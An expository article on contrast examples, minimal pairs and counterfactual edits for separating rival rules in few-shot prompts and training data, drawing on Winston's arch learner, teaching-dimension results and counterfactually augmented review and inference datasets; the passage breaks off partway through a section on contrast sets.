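# Contrast examples: using minimal pairs to separate rival rules in prompts and training data

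## Why a few examples can fit several rules

A contrast example is a labelled example chosen or edited so that two rules that agree on all the other examples give different answers on it. People use them when they teach a machine learning model a task by showing it cases, with or without a description in words. A short list of cases nearly always fits more than one rule, so the model may follow a rule its teacher did not intend. Nobody notices while new cases resemble the old ones, because both rules still give the same answers. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, call this task ambiguity and warn that it can stay hidden until a model fails in a new setting.

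### The mail filter

Suppose a software company wants a filter that picks out the support messages senior staff should read. An employee goes through last week's mail, marks twenty messages "escalate" and leaves another twenty unmarked. Every marked message is angry and comes from a paying customer, and every unmarked one is calm and comes from a free user. The employee was thinking about tone, but a filter that looked only at account type would reproduce all forty decisions just as well as one that looked only at tone.

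The tone rule and the account rule are *rival rules*, which give the same labels on all the examples shown but different labels on at least one other input. The table shows where they agree.

| Kind of message | Employee's label | Tone rule | Account rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, paying | escalate | escalate | escalate |
| Calm, free | no mark | no mark | no mark |
| Calm, paying | none yet | no mark | escalate |
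| Angry, free | none yet | escalate | no mark |

A thousand more angry messages from paying customers would not help choose between the two rules, but one calm message from a paying customer would. If the employee leaves it unmarked, the account rule is wrong, and if she marks it, the tone rule is wrong. Such a message is a *separating example*, a labelled example on which rival rules disagree, so that its label rules out at least one of them. (Some papers say "disambiguating example".) *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives the closest published parallel, an object classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles. The training data doesn't show whether shape or color matters, but the label of a blue square would.

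Two rules missing from the table also fit all forty messages. The "both" rule is to escalate if the message is angry and the customer pays, and the "either" rule is to escalate if at least one of those is true. If the employee leaves the calm message from a paying customer unmarked, the account rule and the "either" rule no longer fit. The tone rule and the "both" rule still do, and she can separate them by labelling an angry message from a free user. Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of message and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The forty examples cover only two of those kinds, so 2² = 4 rules fit them. Ten such features make 1,024 kinds of message, and after the employee has labelled a hundred of those kinds, 2⁹²⁴ rules still fit. Almost all of these rules are absurd, and the number of contrasts a learner needs in practice depends on how many rules it is at all likely to adopt.

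Since the employee meant tone, the type of account is a *spurious feature*, one that goes along with the label in the data but is not part of the intended rule. Whether a feature is spurious here depends on what the employee intended, not on anything in the forty messages. If the company had wanted to look after its paying customers, tone would have been the spurious feature in the same forty messages. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about its own test tasks, where a user could have intended either of two features.

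Contrast examples help when the task is unclear, but they do little when a message lacks the information needed to classify it. "Great, another outage" might be sarcasm or a joke between old acquaintances, and a filter could get it wrong even if it had learned the tone rule perfectly.

### Pairs, edits and contrast sets

Suppose the employee marks a calm message from a paying customer "escalate". This rules out the tone rule but doesn't establish the account rule, because the message may also be longer than the others or mention an invoice. A *minimal pair* controls for such differences by using two examples that differ in only one feature, whether or not their labels differ. The company could send the same message ("The export has stopped working, could you have a look?") once from a paying account and once from a free one. If the employee escalates only the first, the account must explain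 the difference, since the wording is identical. If she treats them alike, the account doesn't matter, at least for calm messages of this sort. It might still matter for angry ones, as it would under the "both" rule.

A *counterfactual edit* is a small rewrite of an existing example that changes its correct label and leaves the rest alone. An angry paying customer writes, "This is the third time the export has failed and I am sick of it." The employee changes the ending to "could you have a look?" and removes the "escalate" mark. The new version is a separating example because it is calm and comes from a paying account. It forms a minimal pair with the original because the customer and the fault are the same. The person making the edit must already know that tone determines the label, so this technique can convey a rule they have in mind but cannot help them find out what the rule should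 be.

Edits of this kind can also test an existing filter. A *contrast set* is a test example together with several small edits of it, each labelled, used to see which rule a model follows near that example. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) has experts write the edits without reference to any particular model, and keeps these edits out of the training data. The paper distinguishes contrast sets from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model's decision changes although the correct answer does not. In a contrast set the correct answer changes, so a model that follows the intended rule should change its decision too. The paper treats the score as an upper bound on how well the model's rule matches the intended one around that example. A good score is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, since a filter that handles five edits correctly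 may well fail on a sixth that nobody wrote.

### Which rule a model leans towards

The forty messages do not determine which rule the filter will follow, but it will follow something. *Feature bias* is a model's tendency to follow one feature rather than another when the examples support both equally. To measure it, Si and colleagues show a model examples on which two rules agree and then test it on inputs where the rules disagree. For a rule h and a model whose answer on input x is f(x), they define

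h-accuracy = (number of test inputs with f(x) = h(x)) ÷ (number of test inputs).

Suppose a filter is tested on a hundred messages, fifty calm ones from paying customers and fifty angry ones from free users. If it follows the tone rule on eighty of them, its tone accuracy is 0.8 and its account accuracy is 0.2. The two figures always add up to 1 because each answer matches exactly one of the rules. The even split prevents a filter that escalates everything from appearing to favor one feature. Such a filter would match the account rule on the first fifty messages and the tone rule on the second fifty, so it would score 0.5 on both, as it should, since it has no preference for either feature. With ninety calm messages and ten angry ones, the same filter would appear to have a strong bias towards account type.

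The company may also have ten thousand old messages without labels and time to label only fifty. *Uncertainty sampling* means asking for the labels of those unlabelled examples on which the model is least sure of its answer. In the version that Tamkin and colleagues use in the active-learning paper, each unlabelled example x gets the score

a(x) = −max p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y, and the maximum picks out its favourite label. People then label the examples with the highest scores. If the filter gives "escalate" a probability of 0.97 for an angry paying message, the score is −0.97. If it gives 0.55 for a calm paying one, the score is −0.55, and that message goes to the employee first. In this way the procedure can turn up separating examples even if nobody at the company has thought about account types. It has an obvious weak point, though.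 A filter with a strong bias towards account type might escalate the calm paying message with a probability of 0.95, and the procedure would then pass over the one message that could correct it.

### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

A labelled example can reach a language model in two places. The first is the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. A labelled example in the prompt is called a *demonstration*, and the model is meant to infer the task from it without any change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output). The company would put the forty messages in the prompt, each followed by its label, and add the new message at the end. The model gives each possible label a probability as the next piece of text, and the filter uses the more probable one. If the company swaps the demonstrations, the next answer may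 follow a different rule, and if it deletes them, they no longer have any effect. Si and colleagues, who worked with the short prompts of early 2023, gave sixteen as a typical number of demonstrations. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but people who write examples by hand still tend to write few.

Examples can also be used in training, where a program compares the model's output on each example with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to make the label more probable, and repeats this many times. The company would usually start from a pretrained model, which a developer has already trained on a large, general collection of text or images. This further training is called fine-tuning. The changes to the weights persist, so the prompt no longer needs to contain examples. Training on the forty messages will push the error towards zero whether the weights come to encode tone or account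 type, so a low training error is no evidence that the filter has learned the intended rule. A mistake is also harder to fix than in a prompt, because it requires new training data and another round of training rather than just an edit.

A separating example logically excludes the same rules in a prompt as in training data, but its actual effect may differ. In a prompt, one calm message from a paying account has to outweigh about thirty-nine messages that fit either rule, plus any bias the model already had. In training, the program can keep adjusting the weights until the model gets that message right, but a large model may do this by memorising the message, in which case the filter would still follow account type with a single exception.

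### The limit on what examples can exclude

The rule "account type, except for that one message" also fits every label. Anyone can produce more rules like it by taking a rule that fits a finite list of examples and reversing its answer on one input that is not on the list. The new rule fits equally well, so finitely many examples never exclude every rule but one. In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil who has practised adding two with numbers up to 1000 is asked to go further. He writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012 and believes he is carrying on as before. Going over the old examples again does not help, because they fit "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000" just as well. Nelson Goodman's case, from 1955, is the invented word "grue", which *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) defines as green before some time t or blue after it. Every green emerald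 found before t supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally well. Similarly, the mail filter could go by tone until New Year and by account type afterwards, and no message from this year could separate that rule from the tone rule. Goodman concluded that "green" wins only because it is entrenched in how people already classify things, which might be an accident of history. Philosophers still propose other answers, as *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) does. Wittgenstein thought the paradox rested on a misunderstanding, since a doubt can be possible without anyone actually having it. Saul Kripke's reading of him, which is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), is much more sceptical. Teaching by example can go ahead before that dispute is settled, but it has the same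 limit, in that a contrast only decides between rules the learner would otherwise consider.

A rule is a candidate for a model if a modest number of examples could get the model to follow it, even if the model never lists the rule and weighs it up. For a pretrained language model, most of the 2⁹²⁴ rules are not candidates. In pretraining, the model learned to predict text, and a writer's anger affects which words come next, while whether the message has an even number of letters hardly matters. Pretraining therefore tends to produce internal features for things like tone and topic, and a few examples are enough to attach a label to an existing feature.

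Some direct evidence for this comes from images. Tamkin, Nguyen and their co-authors used photographs of land birds and water birds that researchers had edited onto backgrounds of land or water. They trained linear classifiers, which can only draw a flat boundary, on the second-to-last layer of several image networks to recognise both the type of bird and the type of background. The combinations of bird and background were far easier to separate in pretrained networks than in networks without pretraining. The background was the spurious feature in that data, so pretraining had made the wrong feature easy to pick up along with the right one.

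For the mail filter, pretraining likewise eliminates the even-letters rule but leaves the tone and account-type rules both possible. Si and colleagues argue that a few demonstrations can succeed only if the model's inductive bias (its preference among rules that fit the examples equally well) happens to suit the task, or if something else in the prompt, such as an instruction, supplies the right preference.

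Experiments since 1970 bear on three practical questions about contrasts. The first is how many are needed. The filter might need a single calm message from a paying customer, or several hundred. The second is whether contrasts teach anything beyond the feature they change. A filter given many pairs that differ only in tone might still go by message length, which nobody varied. The third is how contrasts compare with stating the rule in words, since the company could have written "escalate angry messages, whatever the account" at the top of the prompt.

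## Winston's arch program and how many contrasts a rule needs

In 1970 Patrick Winston, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finished a program that learned what an arch is from a few scenes of toy blocks. His thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, relied on what he called a *near miss*, a non-example that differs from a correct example in only one respect. A near miss and the correct example form a minimal pair with different labels. Two near misses were enough to teach the program the two conditions that matter for an arch. The reasons two were enough also let us count the contrasts that other kinds of rule need.

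### Learning "arch" from four scenes

The program converted each scene into a network, with a node for each block and links for relations such as "supports" and "touches". Winston built in the ability to recognise these relations, so the program only had to learn which of them make something an arch. Minsky and Papert (1971) follow the program through four scenes in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

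| Scene | Teacher's label | Difference from the stored description | Change to the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A brick lying across two upright blocks | arch | nothing stored yet | the program stores the whole network |
| 2. The same, with the uprights pushed together | not an arch | the uprights touch | the uprights must not touch |
| 3. The same blocks, with the top one no longer resting on the uprights | not an arch | the support links are missing | the uprights must support the top |
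| 4. A wedge lying across the uprights | arch | the shape of the top block | the top can be any prism |

After scene 1 the program has a description of one arch but can't tell which parts of it matter, because it has recorded the support links in the same way as the shape of the top block. When scene 2 arrives, the program compares the new network with those in its memory, which include tables and towers, and finds that "arch" is the closest. It then finds the only difference between the two networks, which is that the uprights touch in scene 2. Since the teacher says scene 2 is not an arch, the contact must be the reason, and the program adds a mark to the description that rules it out. Scene 3 works the same way, except that the program now marks a link as required. In *Lecture 15*, a class recorded in 2010, Winston labels the marked links "must not touch" and "must support".

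Further arches loosen the description. To cover the wedge in scene 4, the program searches its memory for the smallest class that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism". If the teacher had used a pyramid, the program would have needed the broader class "object". In the lecture Winston also shows the program a red-topped arch after a white-topped one, and the description changes to "red or white". A blue top then removes the color restriction, provided red, white and blue are the only colors in the program's world. He says that examples always generalise the description and near misses always specialise it.

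A near miss can sometimes justify either requiring a feature or forbidding one. In an MIT OpenCourseWare class discussion of the program, every arch so far has been blue and a red copy is a near miss, so the program might require blue. If the earlier arches came in many colors and only orange fails, forbidding orange gives a shorter description than listing every allowed color.

The program has now learned that an arch is a prism resting on two uprights that do not touch. It will accept uprights of other shapes because no near miss has made their shape a requirement. Minsky and Papert admit that this isn't quite an adult's idea of an arch, since the definition includes no passage or hole. They add that a child could get the same four labels without a teacher by trying to build an obstacle for a toy car. The car fits through scenes 1 and 4, cannot get through scene 2, and meets no real obstacle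 in scene 3.

### Non-examples that differ in two respects

Suppose the first arch had a white top, and the teacher then pushed the uprights together and also painted the top red. The label "not an arch" would fit several rules: arches must not have touching uprights, they must not have red tops, they must not have either, or they must not have both at once. If the program learns only the color rule, it will reject good arches with red tops and keep accepting structures whose uprights touch. If it forbids each difference separately, it will correctly reject structures with touching uprights but still reject good arches with red tops. A red-topped arch shown later would reveal the mistake, but by then the program may have made other changes that depend on it. Minsky and Papert warn that showing examples in the wrong order can force the program to back up or start again.

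The program guards against learning the wrong condition by ranking the differences it finds. Minsky and Papert think support and contact should outrank color and particular shapes when the subject is building with blocks. With that ranking, the program would pick out contact as the difference that matters in the scene above and learn the right condition. The ranking is a feature bias that a programmer put in by hand, and it would be harmful in a task where color mattered.

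What counts as a single difference also depends on how the program describes a scene. Scene 3 loses two support links, one for each upright, but Winston counts them as one kind of difference that occurs twice. Minsky and Papert imagine two scenes in which all the left-right and front-back relations have changed places. If the program can describe a rotation about a vertical axis, the scenes differ in one respect; otherwise, they differ in many. Similarly, rewriting an angry message as a calm one may require changing a dozen words, and whether a language model treats that as one change or twelve depends on features that nobody designed.

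### Rules that require several features

Winston's arch is a rule of the form "all of these must be true", and for such rules we can count the necessary examples exactly. For example, suppose a mail filter should escalate a message if and only if it has k particular features, such as being angry and coming from a paying customer, out of n that a learner might consider. The learner starts with a message that has all n features, which needs no label because every rule of this form escalates it. The learner then removes one feature at a time from that original message and asks for the label of each new version. If removing a feature changes the label, the rule requires that feature; otherwise the feature is irrelevant. After n such changes, only one rule remains.

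Someone who does not know the rule in advance cannot guarantee finding it with fewer than n labels. Each of the n features is either required or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible rules. In the worst case, each yes-or-no label leaves at least half of the remaining rules, so narrowing them to one takes at least n labels.

A teacher who already knows the rule can use fewer. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, define the *teaching dimension* of a set of rules as follows. For each rule, find the smallest number of labelled examples that fit that rule and no other rule in the set. The teaching dimension is the largest of these numbers, so it gives the cost of the hardest rule to teach. For rules that require k of n features, they prove that the teacher needs

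min(k + 1, n) examples.

The teacher begins with a positive example that has the k required features and none of the others. This eliminates every rule that requires any other feature. The other k examples are near misses, each a copy of the first with one required feature removed. Each shows that the missing feature is necessary, because nothing else has changed. If the rule requires all n features, no feature is irrelevant, so the teacher can skip the positive example and use n near misses. With 20 features of which 3 matter, the teacher needs 4 examples, and someone who tests one feature at a time needs 20.

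The proof that fewer non-examples are not enough relies on the same weakness as the red arch with touching uprights. A non-example that lacks two required features shows only that at least one of them is necessary. If the teacher gives only k − 1 non-examples, the learner can pick one missing required feature from each and form a rule that requires only those features. This rule has at most k − 1 features but fits every label, so it remains a rival to the correct rule.

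Winston's program also had to learn that the uprights must not touch. Goldman and Kearns show that if a rule can require some features to be present and others to be absent, the number of examples needed rises to min(k + 2, n + 1). The teacher now needs two positive examples that agree on the features in the rule and differ on all the others. In their example, five features are written as a string of ones and zeros, and the rule requires the first to be absent and the second and fifth to be present. The positive examples are 01001 and 01111, which show that the third and fourth features can take either value. The negative examples are 11001, 00001 and 01000, each of which changes one of the rule's features in the first string.

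The arch lesson fits this construction. If the only features are support, contact and whether the top is a brick, then k is 2 and n is 3, and the formula gives four examples. Scenes 1 and 4 are the positive examples and differ only in the shape of the top. Scenes 2 and 3 are the near misses. If there were more irrelevant features, four scenes would still be enough only if scene 4 changed all of them at once.

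These figures depend on which rules the learner might adopt. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of message and the company wants to escalate all of them. The rivals are the 1,000 rules that each escalate every kind except one. Each labelled message rules out only one rival, so the teacher has to show all 1,000 kinds. Goldman and Kearns use a set of rules like this to show that the teaching dimension can be as high as the number of rules minus one. They also show that removing one rule from such a set reduces the teaching dimension to one. In the mail example, once "escalate everything" is removed, the teacher can convey any remaining rule with one message of the kind it doesn't escalate.

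The learner can also need fewer examples if it has a helpful bias. Goldman and Kearns compare their measure, the teaching dimension, with an earlier one by Balas Natarajan, in which the learner always adopts the most restrictive rule that fits. When rules can only require features to be present, such a learner needs just the first positive example. It treats every feature in that example as necessary, which is correct because the teacher has left out all the irrelevant ones. The teaching dimension assumes no such bias, so it is the safer figure to plan with when nobody knows how the learner chooses between rules.

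### One feature among eight

Now suppose the company escalates messages on the basis of exactly one feature, and there are eight candidates. A message with all eight gets escalated. An employee who removes one feature at a time might find the right one immediately, or might remove seven without any change in the label and conclude that it must be the eighth. The worst case is therefore seven labels. If all eight are equally likely, the average is

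(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 7) ÷ 8 = 4.375.

Removing four features together is quicker. If the label changes, the right feature is among those four, and otherwise it is among the rest. Removing two of the remaining four leaves two candidates, and removing one of those identifies the right feature. This takes three labels, since 2³ = 8. With 1,000 candidates, removing one feature at a time takes up to 999 labels, while halving takes up to 10. A teacher who knows the answer needs only one example, a message with the right feature and none of the other candidates, because the label "escalate" then excludes every rival.

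Winston's program needed his rule because it had to draw a definite conclusion from each scene, and a non-example with four differences does not support one. The halving method's first contrast can differ from the original in four respects because the method keeps a list of the features the rule could still depend on and uses later labels to narrow it. Halving is faster here because there are only eight possible rules. If any number of the eight features could be necessary, there would be 2⁸ = 256 rules, and no method could guarantee an answer in fewer than eight labels.

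In his lecture, Winston similarly distinguishes teaching people, who cannot hold many examples in mind, from teaching computers, which can take them all at once. He describes a program by Ryszard Michalski that uses the same steps as the arch program on a whole batch of labelled cases. It starts from one positive case, then loosens and tightens the description until it covers the positive cases and leaves out the negative ones. There are too many possible sequences of steps to try them all, so the program keeps only the most promising few as it goes. According to Winston, its descriptions of soybean diseases were better than those in the plant pathology books.

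### When either of two features is enough

Changing one feature at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose the company escalates a message if it is angry *or* comes from a paying customer. The employee starts with an angry message from a paying customer. She makes it calm, and the label stays the same because the customer still pays. She then restores the anger and moves the message to a free account, and the label stays the same because the message is angry. Both features now look irrelevant, although together they determine every label. She would have to remove both at once to change the label.

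One remedy is to start from a negative example, such as a calm message from a free user, which nobody escalates. Adding either anger or a paid account then changes the label. The result that Goldman and Kearns prove for "all of these" rules has a counterpart for "at least one of these" rules. The teacher gives one negative example that lacks the k relevant features and has all the others, followed by k positive examples that each add one relevant feature. The number of examples needed is again min(k + 1, n).

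But the employee has to know what kind of rule it is before she can choose the right starting point. Starting from a calm, free message would not separate "angry or paying" from "angry or paying, but not both", since adding either feature alone changes the label under both rules. With two features, she can label all four combinations. Ten features have too many combinations for that, so it is more practical to try all 10 single changes and all 45 two-feature changes. That would catch the "angry or paying" rule from any starting point, but it could miss a rule that accepts any one of three features.

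Many real rules combine the two forms. A company might escalate a message if it is angry and from a paying customer, or if it reports lost data. Goldman and Kearns show that a teacher can teach each alternative separately, using examples in which the others are false. If the rule has m alternatives that mention L features in total, L + m examples are enough. This rule has two alternatives and three features, so five examples are enough. The positive examples are an angry message from a paying customer and a calm report of lost data from a free user. The negative examples are an angry message from a free user, a calm message from a paying customer, and a calm message from a free user, none of which mentions lost data. This works only if the learner knows how many alternatives the rule has. Otherwise, it could learn both alternatives from these examples and still add a third that none of them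 rules out.

### When random examples are enough

People often label whatever messages happen to come in, and that may be enough if the rival features are not too closely correlated with the right one. Suppose account type and tone suggest the same label in 95% of the company's mail. Each random message then has a 5% chance of being a separating example. If an employee puts 16 random messages in a prompt, the chance that none of them separates the two rules is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%.

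| How often the two rules agree | Chance that 16 random examples contain no separating one | Random examples for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.0001 | 5 |
| 75% | 0.01 | 11 |
| 95% | 0.44 | 59 |
| 99% | 0.85 | 299 |
| 100% | 1 | no number is enough |

If the rules agree only three times out of four, the employee can stop worrying about this rival after labeling 16 messages. If they agree 95% of the time, she could label 59 messages or write one contrast by hand. Writing the contrast takes much less work, and if she makes it by editing one feature of an existing message, no other difference can explain its label. But she has to know which feature to vary, whereas random messages also test rivals she hasn't thought of. Letting the model pick the messages it labels with the least confidence is an attempt to combine some of both advantages.

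Random messages are less likely to separate tone from every rival when there are several. If ten spurious features each agree with tone 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that 16 random messages include a separating example for every feature is about 0.56¹⁰, or 0.3%. With 59 messages, the chance is still only about 61%.

With ten features, 273 random examples are enough to rule out, with more than 95% probability, every rule that mislabels more than 5% of messages. A rule may require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Each rule with an error rate above 5% has a chance below 0.95ᵐ of fitting m random examples. The chance that any such rule survives is therefore less than 59,049 × 0.95ᵐ, which falls below 5% at m = 273. This is a worst-case guarantee, and fewer examples will often do in practice. If the right rule involves three features,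 a teacher who chooses the examples can identify it exactly with 5. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* uses the same formula for the teacher's number to illustrate how effective well-chosen examples can be.

### Engelmann and Carnine's two principles

Siegfried Engelmann and Douglas Carnine reached similar conclusions about human pupils in *Theory of Instruction* (1982), the book behind the teaching method called Direct Instruction. They wanted lessons that allow only one interpretation. Athabasca University's *Engelmann's Theory of Instruction* illustrates this with an invented word, "vudged", which the teacher conveys by showing things that are vudged and things that are not. According to Athabasca University's *Engelmann Glossary*, the theory assumes only that a learner can pick up a quality from examples and generalise to other things that share it. If the pupil draws the wrong conclusion,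 the teacher should first look for a fault in the examples.

One of their principles is to put examples that differ only slightly next to each other and label them differently. For the mail filter, a teacher would show an angry message and a calm version of it, and mark only the angry one. The other principle is to put examples that differ greatly next to each other and give them the same label. The teacher might show a free user's furious one-line complaint about a bill and a long, bitter letter from the company's largest customer about an outage, and mark both.

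Each principle rules out mistakes that the other allows. If a lesson consists only of small edits to short messages, the pupil will see that tone matters but could still believe that it matters only in short messages. The widely different pair rules out that belief, because the two messages differ in length but have the same label. A pupil who sees only widely different messages with the same label, however, might conclude that the filter escalates everything. Goldman and Kearns's shortest lesson for rules that can require or forbid features contains both kinds of pair. Its two positive examples differ in every irrelevant feature, and each near miss differs from the first positive example in just one relevant feature.

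Carnine and others tested parts of this on human learners. Granzin and Carnine reported in 1977 that careful choice and ordering of examples reduced errors and made teaching more efficient. In 1980 Carnine published a comparison of three ways to present minimally different positive and negative examples, and a study of how variation among examples relates to pupils' misconceptions. Such experiments test the principles more directly than the results of whole Direct Instruction programs do, because those programs also include grouping pupils, scheduling practice and monitoring progress, which could contribute as much to good results as the examples.

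*Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) applies a related theory to people who teach a model. Variation Theory holds that people learn a concept by seeing some aspects of it vary while others stay constant. The researchers' labelling tool, Mocha, generates sentences that fit the model's current rule but that a separate language model would label differently, and asks the user to decide. They compare this to asking someone who defines a sandwich as meat between two slices of bread whether grilled cheese counts. In a study with 18 participants, the tool made labelling more efficient and helped the model match what users meant. However, Mocha also highlights the changed words and shows the new sentences in groups, so the contrasts may not account for all of the improvement.

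Direct Instruction uses explanations as well as examples. *What Direct Instruction is*, a reader's account of Engelmann and Carnine's book, notes that an explanation can speed up learning in some cases. Minsky and Papert make a similar point about physical skills, saying that a child takes perhaps fifteen minutes to learn to walk on stilts, but only five if someone tells the child to keep pulling them up. They offer these times as an illustration and cite no experiment.

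## Film reviews and sentence pairs rewritten to change the label

Nobody can list every difference between two 200-word film reviews, as a teacher can with two arrangements of toy blocks. But an editor can reverse a review's verdict while keeping the film, the plot and most of the wording. In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid several hundred people to make such counterfactual edits, to test whether a classifier trained on both the originals and the edits would stop relying on spurious features such as a film's genre.

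### Rewriting the reviews

The reviews came from a standard dataset of 50,000 user reviews from the film website IMDb, each labelled positive or negative. The researchers excluded the longest fifth of the training reviews and drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. They showed each review to two workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to rewrite it so that the opposite label applied, keep the text coherent, and make no unnecessary changes.

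One reviewer complained about "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. Another reviewer admitted that a film had hardly any action but praised its shocking ending. The worker added in brackets that there was also hardly any reason to keep watching past ten minutes. Other workers made praise sarcastic by putting "deep" and "realistic" in quotation marks.

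The researchers read every rewrite, rejected about 2%, and kept one per review. Sixty reviews had no acceptable rewrite, which left 2,440 pairs. Of these, 1,707 were for training, 245 for choosing settings and 488 for testing. Each rewrite took about five minutes and earned its writer 65 cents.

Workers told to avoid unnecessary changes still edited the same review differently. When two workers rewrote the same review, both changed an average of 25.5% of the word positions that at least one of them changed. This average fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. A long review expresses its verdict in many places, and a worker can reverse the verdict by changing only some of them.

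### Training on one version and testing on the other

The table gives the percentage of test reviews that two kinds of classifier labelled correctly. The support vector machine (SVM) is a linear model that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. BERT is a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the same reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original tests | SVM, revised tests | BERT, original tests | BERT, revised tests |
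|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,414, half of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,414 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

An SVM trained only on the original reviews did no better than chance on the revised ones. Its word weights help explain why. "Horror" counted heavily towards a negative label and "romantic" towards a positive one, because horror films in the data tended to get bad reviews. A worker who turns a bad review of a horror film into a good one has no reason to delete "horror", so in the revised reviews the word is associated with the positive label. An SVM trained only on the revised reviews therefore makes the opposite mistake. In the combined data, the word appears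 about equally often with each label, and the SVM no longer gives it much weight.

Ordinary reviews were a poor substitute for revised ones. The SVM scored only 60.9% on the revised tests when trained on 19,000 ordinary reviews, but 87.3% when trained on 3,414 reviews, half of them revised. The proportion of revised reviews mattered as well as their number. When the researchers added the same 1,707 rewrites to the 19,000 originals, the SVM scored only 76.2%, because originals outnumbered rewrites by eleven to one.

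The rewrites helped BERT much less than the SVM. Replacing half the originals with rewrites, while keeping the training set the same size, raised accuracy on the revised tests by 33 percentage points for the SVM and 9 for BERT. BERT scored 82.2% on those tests after training on 1,707 originals alone, perhaps because genre and verdict were less closely tied in its pretraining text.

The edits could also introduce a new rival rule. If rewritten reviews are recognisable, a model could use genre to predict the label in originals and reverse that rule in rewrites. BERT could tell the two kinds apart 77.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. High scores on both kinds of test review therefore don't prove that a model relies on sentiment alone. Results on text that no worker had edited are better evidence. The researchers tested five kinds of model on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.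 In 14 of the 15 comparisons, models trained on the half-revised set did better than models trained on the same number of original reviews.

### Sentence pairs

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The researchers used SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 such pairs. Its creators had shown workers a description of a scene and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. Many workers developed habits, such as using "no" or "never" in contradictions, so the hypothesis alone often reveals the label.

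Kaushik and his co-authors had workers edit the premise and the hypothesis separately. One SNLI premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows. The original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", is a contradiction. Changing it to "The man wears glasses" makes it an entailment, and "The man wears bifocals" makes it neutral. Other workers kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise. If the hypothesis says there is an elderly woman in a crowd, changing "woman" to "person" in the premise changes the label from entailment to neutral. Each original pair therefore produced four new pairs, two with a revised hypothesis and two with a revised premise. Three further workers checked each label, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data.

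BERT's accuracy on this task, in percent, depended on the training pairs as follows.

| Training pairs | Original tests | All revised tests | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 55.4 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300, including revisions | 73.5 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 64.3 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

When the training sets were the same size, the revisions lowered BERT's score by 4.3 points on original pairs and raised it by 11.7 on revised ones. Training on 500,000 ordinary pairs, sixty times as many, still left BERT 2.8 points behind on the revised tests as a whole. The last two columns show that the advantage of the revisions came entirely from revised premises, since the ordinary pairs did better by 4.7 points on revised hypotheses. A revised premise changes the label but not the hypothesis, so a model that relies only on the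 hypothesis makes the same prediction before and after the revision.

To measure how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label, the researchers trained a smaller network that never saw the premise. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. The network scored 69.0% on original tests after training on 500,000 original hypotheses, and 44.0% after training on 8,300 that included revisions. It scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 original hypotheses, so about 9 points of the 25-point drop come from the smaller training set and about 16 from the revisions.

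The revisions have this effect because three of the five versions of each pair, the original and the two with a new premise, share a hypothesis but have different labels. A network that sees only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with all three labels, so it cannot learn to predict any of them from that sentence. It can still learn something from the rewritten hypotheses, which do not repeat in this way.

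The same design makes the revised premises a strict test of the shortcut. Each hypothesis in that test appears twice, with the two labels it did *not* have originally. If the network gives the original label, it is wrong both times, and if it gives another label, it is right once out of two. A network that recovers the original label 69% of the time should therefore score

(1 − 0.69) ÷ 2 = 15.5%,

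and the measured score was 15.4%.

### Contrast sets and consistency

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Matt Gardner and his co-authors wrote contrast sets for ten existing datasets. They recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets, because they know what abilities it should measure. An edit usually took one to three minutes, so a thousand edits took between 17 and 50 hours.

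Plain accuracy hides something here, because a model can get many edited examples right while following a wrong rule. The paper therefore also reports *contrast consistency*, which gives credit for a set only if the model answers every item in it correctly, including the original:

contrast consistency = (number of sets with every item correct) ÷ (number of sets).

In MATRES, one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide which of two events in a news text happened first. One original sentence reads, "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut." The experts wrote two more versions of it. The table shows how well two wrong rules perform on the set. The first rule orders events as the sentence mentions them, and the second always puts the career progression after the selection.

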